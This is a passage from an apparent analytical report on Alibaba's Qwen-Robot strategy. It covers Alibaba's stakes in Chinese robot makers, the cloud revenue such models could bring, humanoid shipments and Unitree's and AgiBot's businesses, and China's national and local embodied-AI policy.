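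Alibaba also has indirect interests in Unitree through Ant and an investment fund. Ant paid about 30 million yuan in the same round for 0.2245% of Unitree and gave up its voting rights. Alibaba provided 29.5% of the money in the fund, which owned 1.19% of Unitree before the listing. Alibaba's direct holding and its share of these two stakes add up to a little under 0.9% of Unitree, ignoring the fund's fees.

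Alibaba's investment in Unitree gives it no influence over the company. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has shares with ten votes each and controlled about 69% of the votes before the listing, while Hangzhou Haoyue had about 0.2%. Tencent, one of Alibaba's main rivals, put more into the same round. Meituan, Alibaba's competitor in food delivery, is the largest outside shareholder, with 9.7%, according to *Unitree Prices Shanghai IPO, Valuing Chinese Robot Maker at USD9 Billion* (An and Huang, 2026). At the listing price of 150.80 yuan, however, Hangzhou Haoyue's 1.63 million shares were worth about 246 million yuan, four times what it paid.

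In September 2025, Alibaba Cloud led a funding round of nearly 1 billion yuan ($140 million) for X Square Robot, a Shenzhen company founded in December 2023, and promised "multifaceted support", according to Caixin's *Alibaba Cloud Leads $140 Million Round for X Square* (2025). Shenzhen Daily's *Alibaba leads US$100M investment in Shenzhen's X Square Robot* (2025) gives a lower figure of around $100 million and counts it as the company's eighth round. Neither article gives the size of Alibaba's stake. The deal was the cloud unit's first move into embodied AI, according to Caixin, but not the group's, since Alibaba had already bought into Unitree.

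X Square makes its own models, which compete with Qwen-Robot. Its WALL-OSS-1.0-lite came first among the 44 models that Yang and colleagues compared. Financing X Square makes good sense for a seller of computing power, because a company that trains its own models needs a lot of chips, but an investor hoping to make Qwen the standard software for robots would be unlikely to do it.

Alibaba may not remain X Square's only cloud supplier. ByteDance, which has its own cloud business, co-led X Square's next funding round, of 1 billion yuan, in January 2026 (Xu, 2026, *X Square Robot Raises USD143 Million in A++ Round*). By June, X Square's valuation had passed 2.8 billion dollars, and its rounds had been led by Alibaba, ByteDance, Meituan and Xiaomi, according to AAP.

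The other two holdings are in Dexmal, which runs RoboChallenge, and LimX Dynamics, a robot maker. Dexmal raised almost 1 billion yuan over two rounds from investors including Alibaba and the investment arm of the carmaker NIO, according to DealStreetAsia's *China Digest*. Alibaba was one of seven strategic investors in a LimX funding round, according to Gabriella's *Embodied intelligence robotics company LimX Dynamics closes Series A+ funding round*.

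| Company | Date | Round | Alibaba's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimX Dynamics | Early 2025 | Series A+; Series A raised 500 million yuan in all | One of several investors |
| Unitree | June 2025 | New shares before the listing | About 60 million yuan for 0.449% |
| X Square Robot | September 2025 | Nearly 1 billion yuan | Alibaba Cloud led the round |
| Dexmal | November 2025 | Almost 1 billion yuan over two rounds | Reportedly the only investor in the second |

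Alibaba has invested modest sums in companies that make robot bodies, models and tests. These investments help it follow the industry and may introduce it to future cloud customers, but none comes close to giving it control of a robot maker.

### How a free model could earn money

A company can make money by giving a model away if this leads people to rent its computers. On Alibaba's March 2026 earnings call, Eddie Wu said that stronger models make the company's other cloud offerings "more attractive and compelling" to customers, according to National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. He was talking about AI in general. A robot company might rent computing to train a model, test it in simulation, or run it once it is finished (inference), and these uses are worth very different amounts to Alibaba.

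Training is the least promising source of cloud sales when the customer starts from a free model. Training the larger RobotNav took about 140,000 yuan of computing, even assuming a high price, and adapting it to one company's robot should take less. A company like X Square, which builds its own models, is a better customer for training. But a very good free model could reduce that demand if some companies use it instead of building their own.

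Simulation suits a data centre much better. RobotWorld's video generator has 20 billion parameters, too many for a computer that a robot dog could carry, and its videos aren't needed in real time. Customers could generate them overnight, in whatever quantity they were willing to pay for. This market depends on the videos making robots better at their jobs, which the Qwen team has yet to show.

Inference could be the steadiest income, because a working robot needs its model all day. At 50 yuan an hour, the same generous price as before, a robot that occupied a whole rented chip for eight hours a day would bring in about 37,000 yuan a quarter. Alibaba would need nearly 17,000 such robots to add 1% to its cloud revenue, which was 61 billion yuan in the September 2026 quarter. Several robots could probably share a chip, and smaller chips rent for less, so the number of robots needed would be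 higher.

### Pilots and the November results

Alibaba has not named its pilot customers. Jungco takes the pilots as a sign that Alibaba is testing how its robot models fit into cloud services for companies, which is reasonable because the participants already use its cloud. But Mid-East.Info's text of the press release doesn't include the number of participants or whether they pay. In the RobotManip report, the Qwen team thanks AgileX and the National Pilot Base for Embodied Intelligence Applications for their help, but this doesn't show that either is a customer.

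Alibaba's results of 19 November 2026 offer slightly firmer evidence of demand. According to Yicai's *阿里最新财报* (2026), Alibaba listed embodied AI among the sectors whose companies were rapidly expanding their use of its cloud, along with the internet, car, financial and biotechnology industries. Alibaba gave no figure and didn't connect the growth with Qwen-Robot. The growth could have come from robot companies training their own models, as they were already doing before June, rather than from use of Alibaba's models.

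### On-board control and rival clouds

Robots have to react quickly, and a model in a distant data centre may respond too late. In the RynnBrain tests, Alibaba's DAMO researchers dealt with this by running the control model on a workstation connected directly to the robot. The workstation had a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card made for gamers. The model outputs 32 steps of movement at a time and starts on a new set after every five. A much simpler program fills in the movement between steps and sends the robot commands 200 times a second.

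Only the simple program has to be that fast. If each step lasts a thirtieth of a second, as in DAMO's slower control loop, the model has about a sixth of a second between updates, which a nearby data centre could often meet. If the network stalled, the robot would still have most of a second of planned movement left, but it would be pouring the wine using an old image of where the glass was.

Cost is at least as strong an argument for keeping control local. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 at 1,599 dollars, or roughly 11,000 yuan. Even at several times that price, a factory that kept its robots busy would soon save money by buying a card for each one. Running RobotManip on a remote server was convenient for the Qwen team's research, but a paying customer would have little reason to do the same.

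Planning can still be done in the cloud. A robot can take a few seconds to decide which corridor leads to the coffee shop, and the decision benefits from a model far too large to run on the robot. In the umbrella demonstration, the robot consulted its planner over more than twenty turns, and Alibaba could charge for each one. Amap's *ABot-AgentOS* also puts planning and memory in a layer above the robot's controllers and divides the work between the robot and the cloud. If robots come to work this way, Alibaba might give away the navigation model and charge for the general Qwen model that directs it.

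Customers could still use the free models without paying Alibaba. RynnBrain's licence lets a company run it on ByteDance's or Tencent's servers, or on its own. A planner is also fairly easy to replace, because it sends instructions to RobotNav in ordinary words and a few settings, which another company's model could be trained to produce. Alibaba could best protect itself by running its models more cheaply than anyone else, perhaps on T-Head's chips, or by combining them with something rivals don't have, such as Amap's maps.

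For now the chip shortage matters more than any of this, because any chip that Alibaba rents to a robot maker is one it could have rented to another customer. Qwen-Robot can therefore add little to cloud revenue until supply catches up, which Wu expects to start happening in 2028. Until then its main commercial use is to get robot makers used to Alibaba's software, though they can adopt Ant's or X Square's just as cheaply.

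## Unitree, AgiBot and other Chinese humanoid-robot makers

Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoid robots, so they are the obvious customers for Qwen-Robot. But most of their robots perform in shows or serve as laboratory equipment, which creates little demand for Alibaba's models, and the biggest makers are developing their own.

### Counting humanoids

Market researchers disagree about how many humanoids the industry ships. For 2025, CGTN (2026) reports IDC's estimates, and TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports Omdia's. For the first half of 2026, IDC's estimates appear in IT Home's (IT之家) *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) and Ziniu News's (紫牛新闻) *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%，IDC 报告：智元出货规模与营收领先* (2026). Counterpoint's appear in Yang Liang's (杨亮) *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*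 (2026), and Smart Analytics Global's (SAG) appear in Xinzhixun's (芯智讯) *中国厂商拿下全球97%人形机器人市场，智元超宇树居第一* (2026).

| Period | Research firm | World | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | IDC | about 18,000 | about 5,200 | – |
| 2025 | Omdia | about 13,000 | 5,168 | 4,200 |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | – |
| First half of 2026 | Counterpoint | over 22,000 | about 9,700 | over 7,000 |
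| First half of 2026 | SAG | about 19,100 | about 8,400 | about 5,900 |

Unitree disputes its second place for 2025, saying it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids that year, which would put it ahead of AgiBot. According to Unitree's prospectus, that figure excludes two-armed robots on wheels, which AgiBot sells, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a humanoid. The definition mattered less by 2026, when AgiBot led in every count.

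Counterpoint attributes 86% of shipments to the five largest makers, all Chinese, and SAG attributes more than 97% to Chinese makers as a whole. IDC's figure for China is only 77.9%, probably because it counts robots sold in China, regardless of who made them.

Humanoid robots are still a small business. IDC values the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 at just over $740 million, or about 5 billion yuan. Alibaba's AI-related products brought in more than three times as much in the September quarter alone. The average humanoid cost about $30,000, roughly a fifth less than a year earlier.

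Counterpoint expects shipments to pass 50,000 in all of 2026, and SAG expects about 60,000. IDC now forecasts more than 750,000 for 2030, about 50% above its previous forecast. That growth depends partly on factories, logistics companies and households buying robots in large numbers, which they will do only if the robots can do the work.

### Who buys them

Research, education, data collection and shows still made up more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint. Robots that guide visitors or help shoppers made up about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehousing 5%. Factories and warehouses therefore took only about 4,000 humanoids worldwide in those six months.

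IDC similarly puts research and education, performances and government data-collection centres at 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% in 2025. SAG puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, but "commercial" could easily include robots hired to perform in shopping centres, so the figure is poor evidence of factory work.

Data-collection centres buy robots so that their staff can steer them through tasks and record training data. Some of the demand for robots therefore comes from the effort to make robots useful. Factories may take over as buyers if that effort succeeds, but this demand will probably disappear if it fails.

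Rental companies, which hire out humanoids for events, are also an uncertain source of demand. Counterpoint reports that AgiBot's small X2 is widely used for event rentals in China. Unitree warns in its prospectus that cooling demand for rentals could lead to price competition among makers.

Factory use is growing but still limited. Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) reported in late October that the robots were mainly used for commercial shows and research and were not yet widely used on production lines.

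Among humanoids, Qwen-Robot's most natural market is factories, warehouses and shops, which together accounted for a little over a third of shipments, according to Counterpoint. A robot that performs a set dance needs excellent balance, but not a model that can work out where someone left a suitcase. A university laboratory may want such a model, but will often install its own.

### Unitree's accounts

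Unitree's revenue grew more than tenfold in two years, and humanoids overtook robot dogs as its main product. The figures below are from its prospectus, in millions of yuan. Total revenue includes a small amount from outside its main business.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dogs | 119 | 231 | 698 |
| Humanoids | 3 | 107 | 868 |
| Components and other | 35 | 50 | 111 |
| Total revenue | 159 | 393 | 1,699 |
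| Net profit | −11 | 95 | 278 |
| Net profit without one-off items | −18 | 78 | 591 |

Unitree's two profit figures for 2025 differ mainly because of a 349 million yuan non-cash charge for employees' shares. Excluding one-off items, its profit was about 35% of revenue, which is unusually high in an industry where many companies lose money. UBTech had higher revenue that year, at 2.0 billion yuan, but lost 715 million yuan on the same measure.

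Unitree's prices are low, starting at 29,900 yuan for the R1 Air humanoid, 85,000 for the larger G1, and under 10,000 for the Go2 Air robot dog. Its average revenue per humanoid in 2025 was just under 160,000 yuan, so many customers must have bought more expensive versions or larger models. Zheng Cuiying (郑萃颖, 2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, reports that the gross margin on humanoids, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 88% in 2023 to a still-high 63% in 2025. Unitree attributes its low costs largely to making its own core parts, such as motors.

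The robot dogs have so far had more practical uses than the humanoids. Power, oil and chemical companies use them for inspection, and emergency services use them in firefighting and rescue. These jobs require navigating difficult places, which is closer to what Qwen-RobotNav does than the dancing that humanoids perform.

About 44% of Unitree's main revenue in 2025 came from outside mainland China. According to Xinzhixun, the United States banned imports of new Chinese humanoid and four-legged robot models at the end of July 2026. The ban will make it harder for Unitree to grow abroad.

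### The Shanghai listing and the cost of a "brain"

Unitree listed in Shanghai on 19 August 2026 at 150.80 yuan a share. It raised 6.1 billion yuan, above its target of 4.2 billion, according to Caixin's *Chinese Robot-Maker Unitree Soars 629% in Shanghai Debut* (2026). The shares closed 460% higher on the first day, valuing the company at 342 billion yuan, as Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *Unitree's shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China's hard-tech path*. That valuation was about 200 times its 2025 revenue.

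Unitree's share price touched 1,100 yuan on its first day of trading and stood at 666 yuan on 29 October, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). Even at 666 yuan, investors expected Unitree's business to grow far beyond selling robots to laboratories and shows. That growth will require robots that can do more kinds of work.

Unitree divides a robot into a body, a "cerebellum" (the software that controls balance and movement) and a "brain" (the model that interprets instructions and plans the job). It is very good at the body and cerebellum, as its robots' running and somersaults show. Unitree acknowledges in its prospectus that it began to step up work on the brain only in 2024, spent relatively little on it, and had not collected real-world training data on a large scale. At the end of 2025, it had 184 research staff for everything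 from motors to models.

It now plans to spend 2.02 billion yuan on models, nearly half the money it originally set out to raise. That is about 14 times its research and development spending for 2025.

The spending has already begun to reduce profits. In the September 2026 quarter, Unitree's revenue rose 70% from a year earlier to 665 million yuan, but its net profit fell 17% to 113 million. Research and development costs rose 250% to 127 million, or 19% of revenue. *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (Hu Shujuan 胡淑娟, 2026) reports that Unitree attributed the rise mainly to robot models and the computing they need, along with more research staff and new products.

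Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026) calculates that Unitree's gross profit for the first nine months rose by about 284 million yuan, while its research and selling costs together rose by about 327 million. Selling costs tripled to 230 million yuan, partly because Unitree paid for publicity around China's televised Spring Festival gala. Its gross margin fell from 58% in the first quarter to 51% in the third.

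### Unitree's models and the borrowed robot dog

Unitree has released two open-source AI models for robots. UnifoLM-WMA-0, from September 2025, uses a world model to help choose movements. UnifoLM-VLA-0, from January 2026, is a vision-language-action (VLA) model and therefore a direct alternative to Qwen-RobotManip. Unitree says in its prospectus that it had not used its general robot models in products on a large scale by the end of 2025, though it was testing them at sites such as its own factory.

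Hu reports that Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, told a conference this autumn that the company was developing its own model while also working with large-model companies in China and abroad. Hu doesn't name the partners, so this isn't evidence that Alibaba is one of them.

Alibaba and Unitree could divide the work as they did in the suitcase search that Li describes, where Alibaba supplied what Unitree calls the "brain" and Unitree supplied the "cerebellum" and the body.

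The demonstration isn't much evidence of a partnership, however. Unitree sells robots with interfaces and software kits that let customers run their own programs, and universities and technology companies buy the robots for that purpose. Alibaba could have used a Go2 in the same way, in which case it was Unitree's customer.

Qwen-Robot could spread in the same way if a laboratory or inspection company installed RobotNav on a dog it already owned. Cost would limit this to the more expensive machines. The Qwen team's tests used Nvidia's Jetson Thor as the onboard computer, and its developer kit launched at 3,499 dollars, more than twice the price of the cheapest Go2. That is more than a family would pay to equip a pet robot, though a refinery might well pay it for an inspection dog.

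### AgiBot

AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in February 2023, announced its 10,000th robot in March 2026. IDC ranked it first by both revenue and shipments in the first half of that year. Its A series includes full-size humanoids, its G series is for industrial work, and its X series has smaller robots for shows, research and guiding visitors.

AgiBot is aiming for more than 10 billion yuan of revenue in 2027, according to Phoenix Tech's (凤凰网科技) *2026上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300% 前五均为中国厂商* (2026). That is roughly what the world would spend on humanoids in a year at the pace of early 2026, so AgiBot is counting on the market growing very fast.

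AgiBot has more robots in commercial use than most makers. Groups of its G2 robots work on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson Electronics, which makes car parts. Since 24 September 2026, more than 300 AgiBot robots have worked eight hours a day at a Chimelong theme park, and another 100 greet customers in the shops of ASD, a cookware company. Ziniu News's report on the park and shop deployments largely follows AgiBot's own account and gives no figures for how often staff have to step in.

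A stock market listing would give AgiBot money to match Unitree's. AgiBot had not listed on the mainland by August 2026, when Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026) described Unitree as the first humanoid maker to list there. IDC's revenue ranking doesn't show whether AgiBot makes a profit.

AgiBot is a rival to Alibaba because it builds its own models, and it planned to release the next one, GO-3, in autumn 2026. But it is also the most important supplier of real-robot data for RobotManip.

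The data comes from AgiBot World, a public set of recordings made with AgiBot's two-armed G1, a different robot from Unitree's humanoid of the same name. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* states that the Qwen team used the recordings made with grippers, about 2,400 hours covering about 200 types of task. These make up 6% of RobotManip's training hours but nearly a third of the hours recorded on physical robots. Another public dataset, RoboCOIN, added about 430 hours from ten types of robot, including AgiBot's G1, Unitree's G1 and one from Leju, a smaller Chinese maker.

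AgiBot has therefore helped a competitor, presumably without being paid. Sharing its recordings may still have been sensible, because laboratories that train on them have a reason to buy AgiBot's robots, and other companies' models may work better on those robots after training on the recordings. The Qwen team's real-world tests used no AgiBot robot, so they don't show whether this is true of RobotManip.

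### UBTech, Galbot, XPeng and Xiaomi

UBTech, which is listed in Hong Kong, sells mainly to car and electronics factories. It sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and delivered around 1,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. It has raised its 2026 shipment guidance for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. To reach that, it would have to deliver at least four times as many in the second half as in the first. UBTech develops its own AI models for its robots, but it loses money and also sells educational robots, lawnmowers and pool cleaners, so a good outside model could save it a lot of work.

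Galbot shipped more than 1,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026. It has built its own vision-language-action model for industrial work, and in March it announced that its robots had passed acceptance on a production line at CATL, the battery maker. It also works with Meituan on automated pharmacies. Galbot is one of Alibaba's more direct competitors because it already sells robots and a model together for the kind of work RobotManip is meant to do.

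XPeng and Xiaomi are carmakers that have moved into humanoids, and Xiaomi also makes phones. Both develop their own robot models, and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 was trained on far more real-world data than RobotManip. Unitree warns in its prospectus that companies like these have money, supply chains and manufacturing experience that could put pressure on its prices and market share. Those advantages also make them unlikely to need Alibaba.

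Alibaba appears in none of the shipment rankings and has no humanoid of its own known to be on sale. Its closest product is Amap's robot guide dog. For now, the lack of a competing humanoid makes Alibaba a less threatening supplier to humanoid makers than a company like Xiaomi would be.

| Maker | What it has supplied for Qwen-Robot | Its own robot model | Likely customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | The demonstration's Go2; a small share of recordings | UnifoLM | Plausible, especially for robot dogs |
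| AgiBot | About 2,400 hours of recordings | GO series | Unlikely |
| UBTech | Nothing known | Yes | Possible |
| Galbot | Nothing known | Industrial VLA | Unlikely |
| XPeng | Nothing known | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Xiaomi | Nothing known | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Very unlikely |

### The case for buying a shared model

Most humanoid makers can't afford to spend what Unitree plans to spend on AI models, which is nearly eight times the 2025 revenue of Leju, the fifth-largest maker by Counterpoint's count. Leju lost 78 million yuan that year on revenue of 258 million. More than 300 companies around the world made humanoid bodies in 2025, according to a Chinese industry report that Xinzhixun cites, and most of them must be smaller than Leju. If each one built its own model, they would repeat a great deal of expensive work.

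Robot makers that develop their own models might also choose the wrong design. In its prospectus, Unitree describes three competing designs: vision-language-action models (VLAs), models that combine a world model with control, and systems that pair a slow planning model with a fast control model. It says the industry has not reached a consensus. If another design wins, a maker that buys its model can change supplier, but one that has spent years developing its own may have to start again.

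A model trained on many kinds of robot could also be better than one trained on a single maker's machines. In the Qwen team's own test, a skill recorded on one two-armed robot often transferred to another. Small makers would gain the most, because they have few robots at work and so little data.

Finally, a company can buy the software that decides what a robot does without giving up its main strength. Unitree could let RobotNav choose a path and keep its own software for balance and movement, which its rivals find hardest to copy.

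The makers with the most to gain sell very few robots, which limits what Alibaba can earn from them. According to Counterpoint, all the companies outside the top five together shipped only about 3,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. If each robot had used an Alibaba model at a hypothetical price of 5,000 yuan, Alibaba would have earned about 15 million yuan, which its cloud business takes in about every half hour.

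### The case for keeping it in-house

The leading makers have a strong reason to build their own models because robot bodies are getting cheaper. IDC expects competition to shift from hardware towards how well robots plan and carry out tasks. If IDC is right, a maker that buys the same model as everyone else will have to compete largely on the price of its robot bodies. Unitree's falling margins suggest that competing on price could hurt profits.

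Control of the data from working robots may matter just as much. Counterpoint expects the companies that put robots to work, learn from the results and quickly improve their models to be the strongest. AgiBot's 300 theme-park robots together run for about 2,400 hours a day, the same length as all the AgiBot World recordings in RobotManip's training data. Data from greeting visitors is much less useful for training than careful demonstrations of handling objects, but robots on factory lines could provide better data. AgiBot would give up a valuable advantage by letting Alibaba collect this data.

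A robot maker might also hesitate to depend on Alibaba as a supplier, because Alibaba owns shares in the maker's competitors and its mapping business has developed a robot dog.

It is unclear whether RobotManip suits humanoids, because the Qwen team's real-world tests didn't include one. Humanoids also make up very little of its training material, and none of the 15 robots that the team drew into videos of human hands was a humanoid. A humanoid's arms and grippers may be similar enough to those of other robots for the skills to transfer, but a humanoid can lose its balance while reaching for a box, unlike a fixed arm. Makers would have to test for themselves how well the model works on their robots.

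These arguments seem stronger than the case for buying, at least for the companies that sell most of the robots. Unitree has the money to build a model, AgiBot has the robots to collect data, and Xiaomi has already collected a lot of it. Outside models will probably do better with small makers and with customers who install their own software.

A maker that builds its model in-house can still start with one of Qwen's general vision-language models and train it on its own recordings, as Alibaba's robot teams did. It would keep its data and its finished model, and might still rent Alibaba's computers. Unitree's spending on computing is rising, and Alibaba Cloud wants that kind of business. Alibaba could win it without persuading Unitree to give up UnifoLM.

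## China's national policy on embodied AI

Chinese governments buy humanoid robots, invest in the companies that make them, run centres for training them and oversee the industry's standards. Most of the money and orders come from cities, state funds and state-owned companies. The central government's main documents set goals but leave most of the funding to others.

### From the 2023 guidance to the five-year plan

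The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published "guiding opinions" on humanoid robots in November 2023, with no budget or penalties attached. The ministry wanted China to mass-produce humanoids by 2025 and have a secure supply chain for them by 2027. It also asked for robot "brains" based on large AI models, which made the guidance relevant to companies like Alibaba as well as to makers of motors and joints. *Key challenges and technologies of embodied intelligence* (Hao, Tang and Zheng, 2026) quotes the ministry's description of the industry as a new engine of economic growth.

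A document like this works mainly by showing local officials what Beijing wants. Cities then write and fund their own plans. Hangzhou, where Alibaba and Unitree have their headquarters, adopted a humanoid-robot plan for 2024 to 2029, and Shanghai's science and technology commission (上海市科委) lists an embodied-AI plan among the city's measures.

In March 2025, Premier Li Qiang included embodied AI in his annual work report to parliament, which sets the government's priorities for the year. Hao and colleagues note that this was the first time the report had mentioned it. Li promised a mechanism for increasing investment in "future industries", including embodied AI, and said the government would vigorously develop intelligent robots. He did not say how much money would go to either.

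In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. It set a target of more than 70% use of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Phones and computers count as smart devices along with robots, so China could meet the target with very few robots. More important for robotics, the plan calls for national "pilot bases", where companies can test AI products before selling them widely. The Qwen team used one of these bases for RobotManip.

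Li kept embodied AI on his list in the March 2026 work report, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 also includes it. According to Xinhua's *China launches national vocational training ground for embodied robots in Hangzhou* (2026), the plan classes it as a future industry that requires "strategic foresight". Planners use the "future industry" label for technologies they expect to matter later, such as quantum computing. The label seems about right, given how often robots still fail at simple tabletop tasks.

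These documents encourage private companies to build robots and robot models, but none requires it. They also give officials a reason to help.

### State funds and city subsidies

The official sums are large, but most of them cover far more than robots.

| Source of money | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| National venture capital guidance fund | 100 billion yuan from the central government | Young companies in many advanced technologies |
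| Beijing's robot industry fund | 10 billion yuan | Robots |
| Hangzhou's AI industry funds | Over 100 billion yuan (target in a 2025 draft) | All AI |
| State investors in Unitree's listing | About 549 million yuan | Shares in one robot maker |

The national fund, launched in December 2025, is meant to attract other investors and bring the total to about a trillion yuan. At least 70% of its money should go to early-stage companies, so it could help a new robot start-up but not Alibaba.

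Hangzhou's offer is closer to Alibaba's interests. In a draft AI plan released for public comment, the Hangzhou government (杭州市, 2025) proposed sharing the cost of failed experiments with leading developers of AI models. Alibaba is the most obvious candidate in the city, but the draft doesn't show that Alibaba received anything. The 100 billion yuan is the intended total size of all funds investing in AI in the city, which isn't the same as public spending.

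Unitree's stock market listing provides the clearest figures for state investment in a robot company. A notice in *China Securities Journal* (中国证券报, 2026) shows that the national social security fund bought about 141 million yuan of shares through three portfolios. Investment arms of China National Petroleum, China Southern Power Grid and China Telecom each bought about 136 million yuan. Together, these purchases made up about 9% of the 6.1 billion yuan that Unitree raised.

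These state investors paid the same 150.80 yuan a share as everyone else, so the purchase was not a subsidy. DeepSeek, the private AI company from Hangzhou, invested about as much as the social security fund and agreed to hold its shares for three years, compared with one year for the state investors. Oil and power companies also have a practical interest in Unitree because they use robot dogs for inspection.

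Officials say this support has produced a huge industry, but their figures are hard to believe. Xinhua reports that Hangzhou's embodied-robotics companies had an output of 106.8 billion yuan in 2025. In *机器人进厂入户，如何实现关键一跃*, Shi Liwei, Xia Dan and Ying Lei (施力维、夏丹、应磊, 2026) put the 2025 robot output of all of Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, at 70.7 billion yuan, which is less than the figure for Hangzhou alone. Hao and colleagues cite an industry estimate of just 5.3 billion yuan for the entire Chinese embodied-AI market in 2025.

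The figures presumably measure different things. Hangzhou's 2026 robot law defines the industry to include parts, software, data services and "associated" industries that develop around the use of robots. Under a definition that broad, the 106.8 billion yuan is a poor measure of how many robots have been sold.

### Public training grounds

Governments have spent heavily on places where robots can practise and staff can record training data. Dou Hanyang (窦瀚洋, 2026), in *走出实验室，机器人迎来中试“考场”*, quotes Li Xingteng, a manager at the national pilot base in Hangzhou, as saying that recording a humanoid's whole-body movements takes one or two staff per robot and that less than half of the data is usable. A simple movement can need thousands of recordings.

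By the end of June 2026, China had more than 70 public training grounds for embodied AI in use and another 46 under construction or planned. Wu Yixuan and Wang Nan (吴奕萱、王楠, 2026), in *多地推进具身智能公共验证训练平台建设*, take these figures from a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. More than half of China's provinces have a training ground, and newer ones are appearing in quite small cities.

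A robot training centre in Beijing's Shijingshan district has 10,000 square metres of full-size copies of factories, homes and care facilities, according to the Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025). Robots there practise wiping tables and sorting rubbish. Another Beijing centre, in Yizhuang, has ten kinds of setting. If a model trained on the first batch of data fails somewhere, the centre collects more there.

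A public centre makes sense if many companies can use its recordings, but this is difficult while their robots differ so much. Shi, Xia and Ying quote Cui Yuxiang, an algorithm specialist at a robot centre in Ningbo, who says that teaching a robot to grasp one shape of cup may take more than a hundred recordings, and that a new shape means starting again. He wants common rules for collecting data. The Qwen team had the same difficulty with public datasets.

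Without common rules, different training grounds could easily record the same few chores in incompatible ways. Li Jing, a fund manager whom Wu and Wang interviewed, warned against collecting the same data repeatedly and suggested that each region specialise in settings it already has. A port city, for instance, could record cargo handling and leave coffee-making to other regions.

### Finding work for the robots

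In June 2026 the industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies launched a joint drive to put humanoids and other embodied-AI products to work. They want more than 100 uses with a clear commercial or practical purpose, and routine deployment at representative sites by the end of the year, according to PolicyCN's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*. This is the closest national policy comes to a requirement. The regulator oversees some of China's largest industrial companies and can press them to provide sites, which it could never do with Alibaba.

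Under Shanghai's application rules for the drive, either the company that will use the robots or the robot maker can lead a bid, together with suppliers of models and parts. Applicants must identify a real workplace, such as a single post on a production line, and show that using a robot there is economically feasible. They should alter the workplace as little as possible. They must also state the total investment, the measurable result they expect and how much each partner will contribute, which implies that companies will put in their own money.

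Hangzhou has gone further by passing a regulation on embodied-AI robots, the first local law on the industry in China, which took effect on 1 May 2026. The draft required public bodies and state-owned companies to open their sites to robots before others did. It also encouraged "cooperative innovation" purchasing, in which a buyer that can't find a suitable product shares the risk of developing one and commits to buying the result. The city's explanatory note on the draft doesn't give a budget for such purchases.

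Xinhua's *Lab meets real world at China's robot "vocational school"* (2026) describes 15 traffic robots that have worked at Hangzhou's junctions and tourist sites since the day the law took effect. Together they issue about 3,500 spoken reminders and deal with just over 500 members of the public a day. Over an eight- or nine-hour shift, each robot gives about one reminder every two minutes and has about four conversations an hour. A loudspeaker could do a good part of this work, and none of it requires the handling skill that Qwen-RobotManip is supposed to provide.

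Public demand matters a great deal to makers of humanoids but less to a company selling robot models, because a data centre that buys a robot for a person to steer doesn't need a model to steer it.

### Standards and safety

The industry ministry set up a standards committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI in late 2025. Its vice-chairs include Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, and an AgiBot co-founder, Peng Zhihui, so the two biggest makers have a say in the rules they will follow. In early 2026 the committee published a six-part framework, one part of which covers safety and ethics. The framework lists standards to be written, and robots can't be tested against them until they are finished.

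Shanghai has a separate project to write standards for training grounds. The Pudong government reports in *First national-level embodied intelligence pilot lands in Pudong* (2025) that the national standards authority announced the project in September 2025 as the first of its kind for embodied AI. A humanoid-robot centre in Shanghai leads it, with sub-centres elsewhere and partners including Huawei. Wu and Wang report plans for more than 80 standards, covering physical and simulated training grounds, robots and their parts, and specific uses. If other cities adopt the standards, recordings from one centre should become much more useful to others.

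Hangzhou's law takes a light approach to safety. According to the explanatory note, the drafters' principle was to promote more and restrain less. Developers, makers and operators must meet mandatory technical rules, and whoever builds or runs a training ground is responsible for safety there. After a leak of sensitive personal data, companies must act at once and notify those affected. For less serious problems, the drafters preferred warnings and advice to punishment, and they wanted the city to try "observation periods" and supervised trials for new products.

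That approach is reasonable for a robot that pours coffee, but harder to defend for a full-size humanoid that could fall on someone. The drafters proposed stricter or looser rules depending on how autonomous a robot is and where it works, but the explanatory note doesn't include the numbers a city will need to apply them, such as a maximum force or a minimum stopping distance.

The law's definition of the industry includes companies that develop only models and software, so it covers Alibaba's robot work in Hangzhou even though Alibaba doesn't make the arms its model moves. The Qwen reports contain no discussion of physical safety, and a clear national standard would give the team something to test against.

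### More than 150 makers

On 27 November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, warned that the humanoid robot industry was getting crowded. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said China had more than 150 humanoid makers, more than half of them start-ups or companies from other industries. She worried that very similar products would flood the market and squeeze out research. The agency promised rules for entering and leaving the industry, more work on core technologies, and shared facilities for training and testing.

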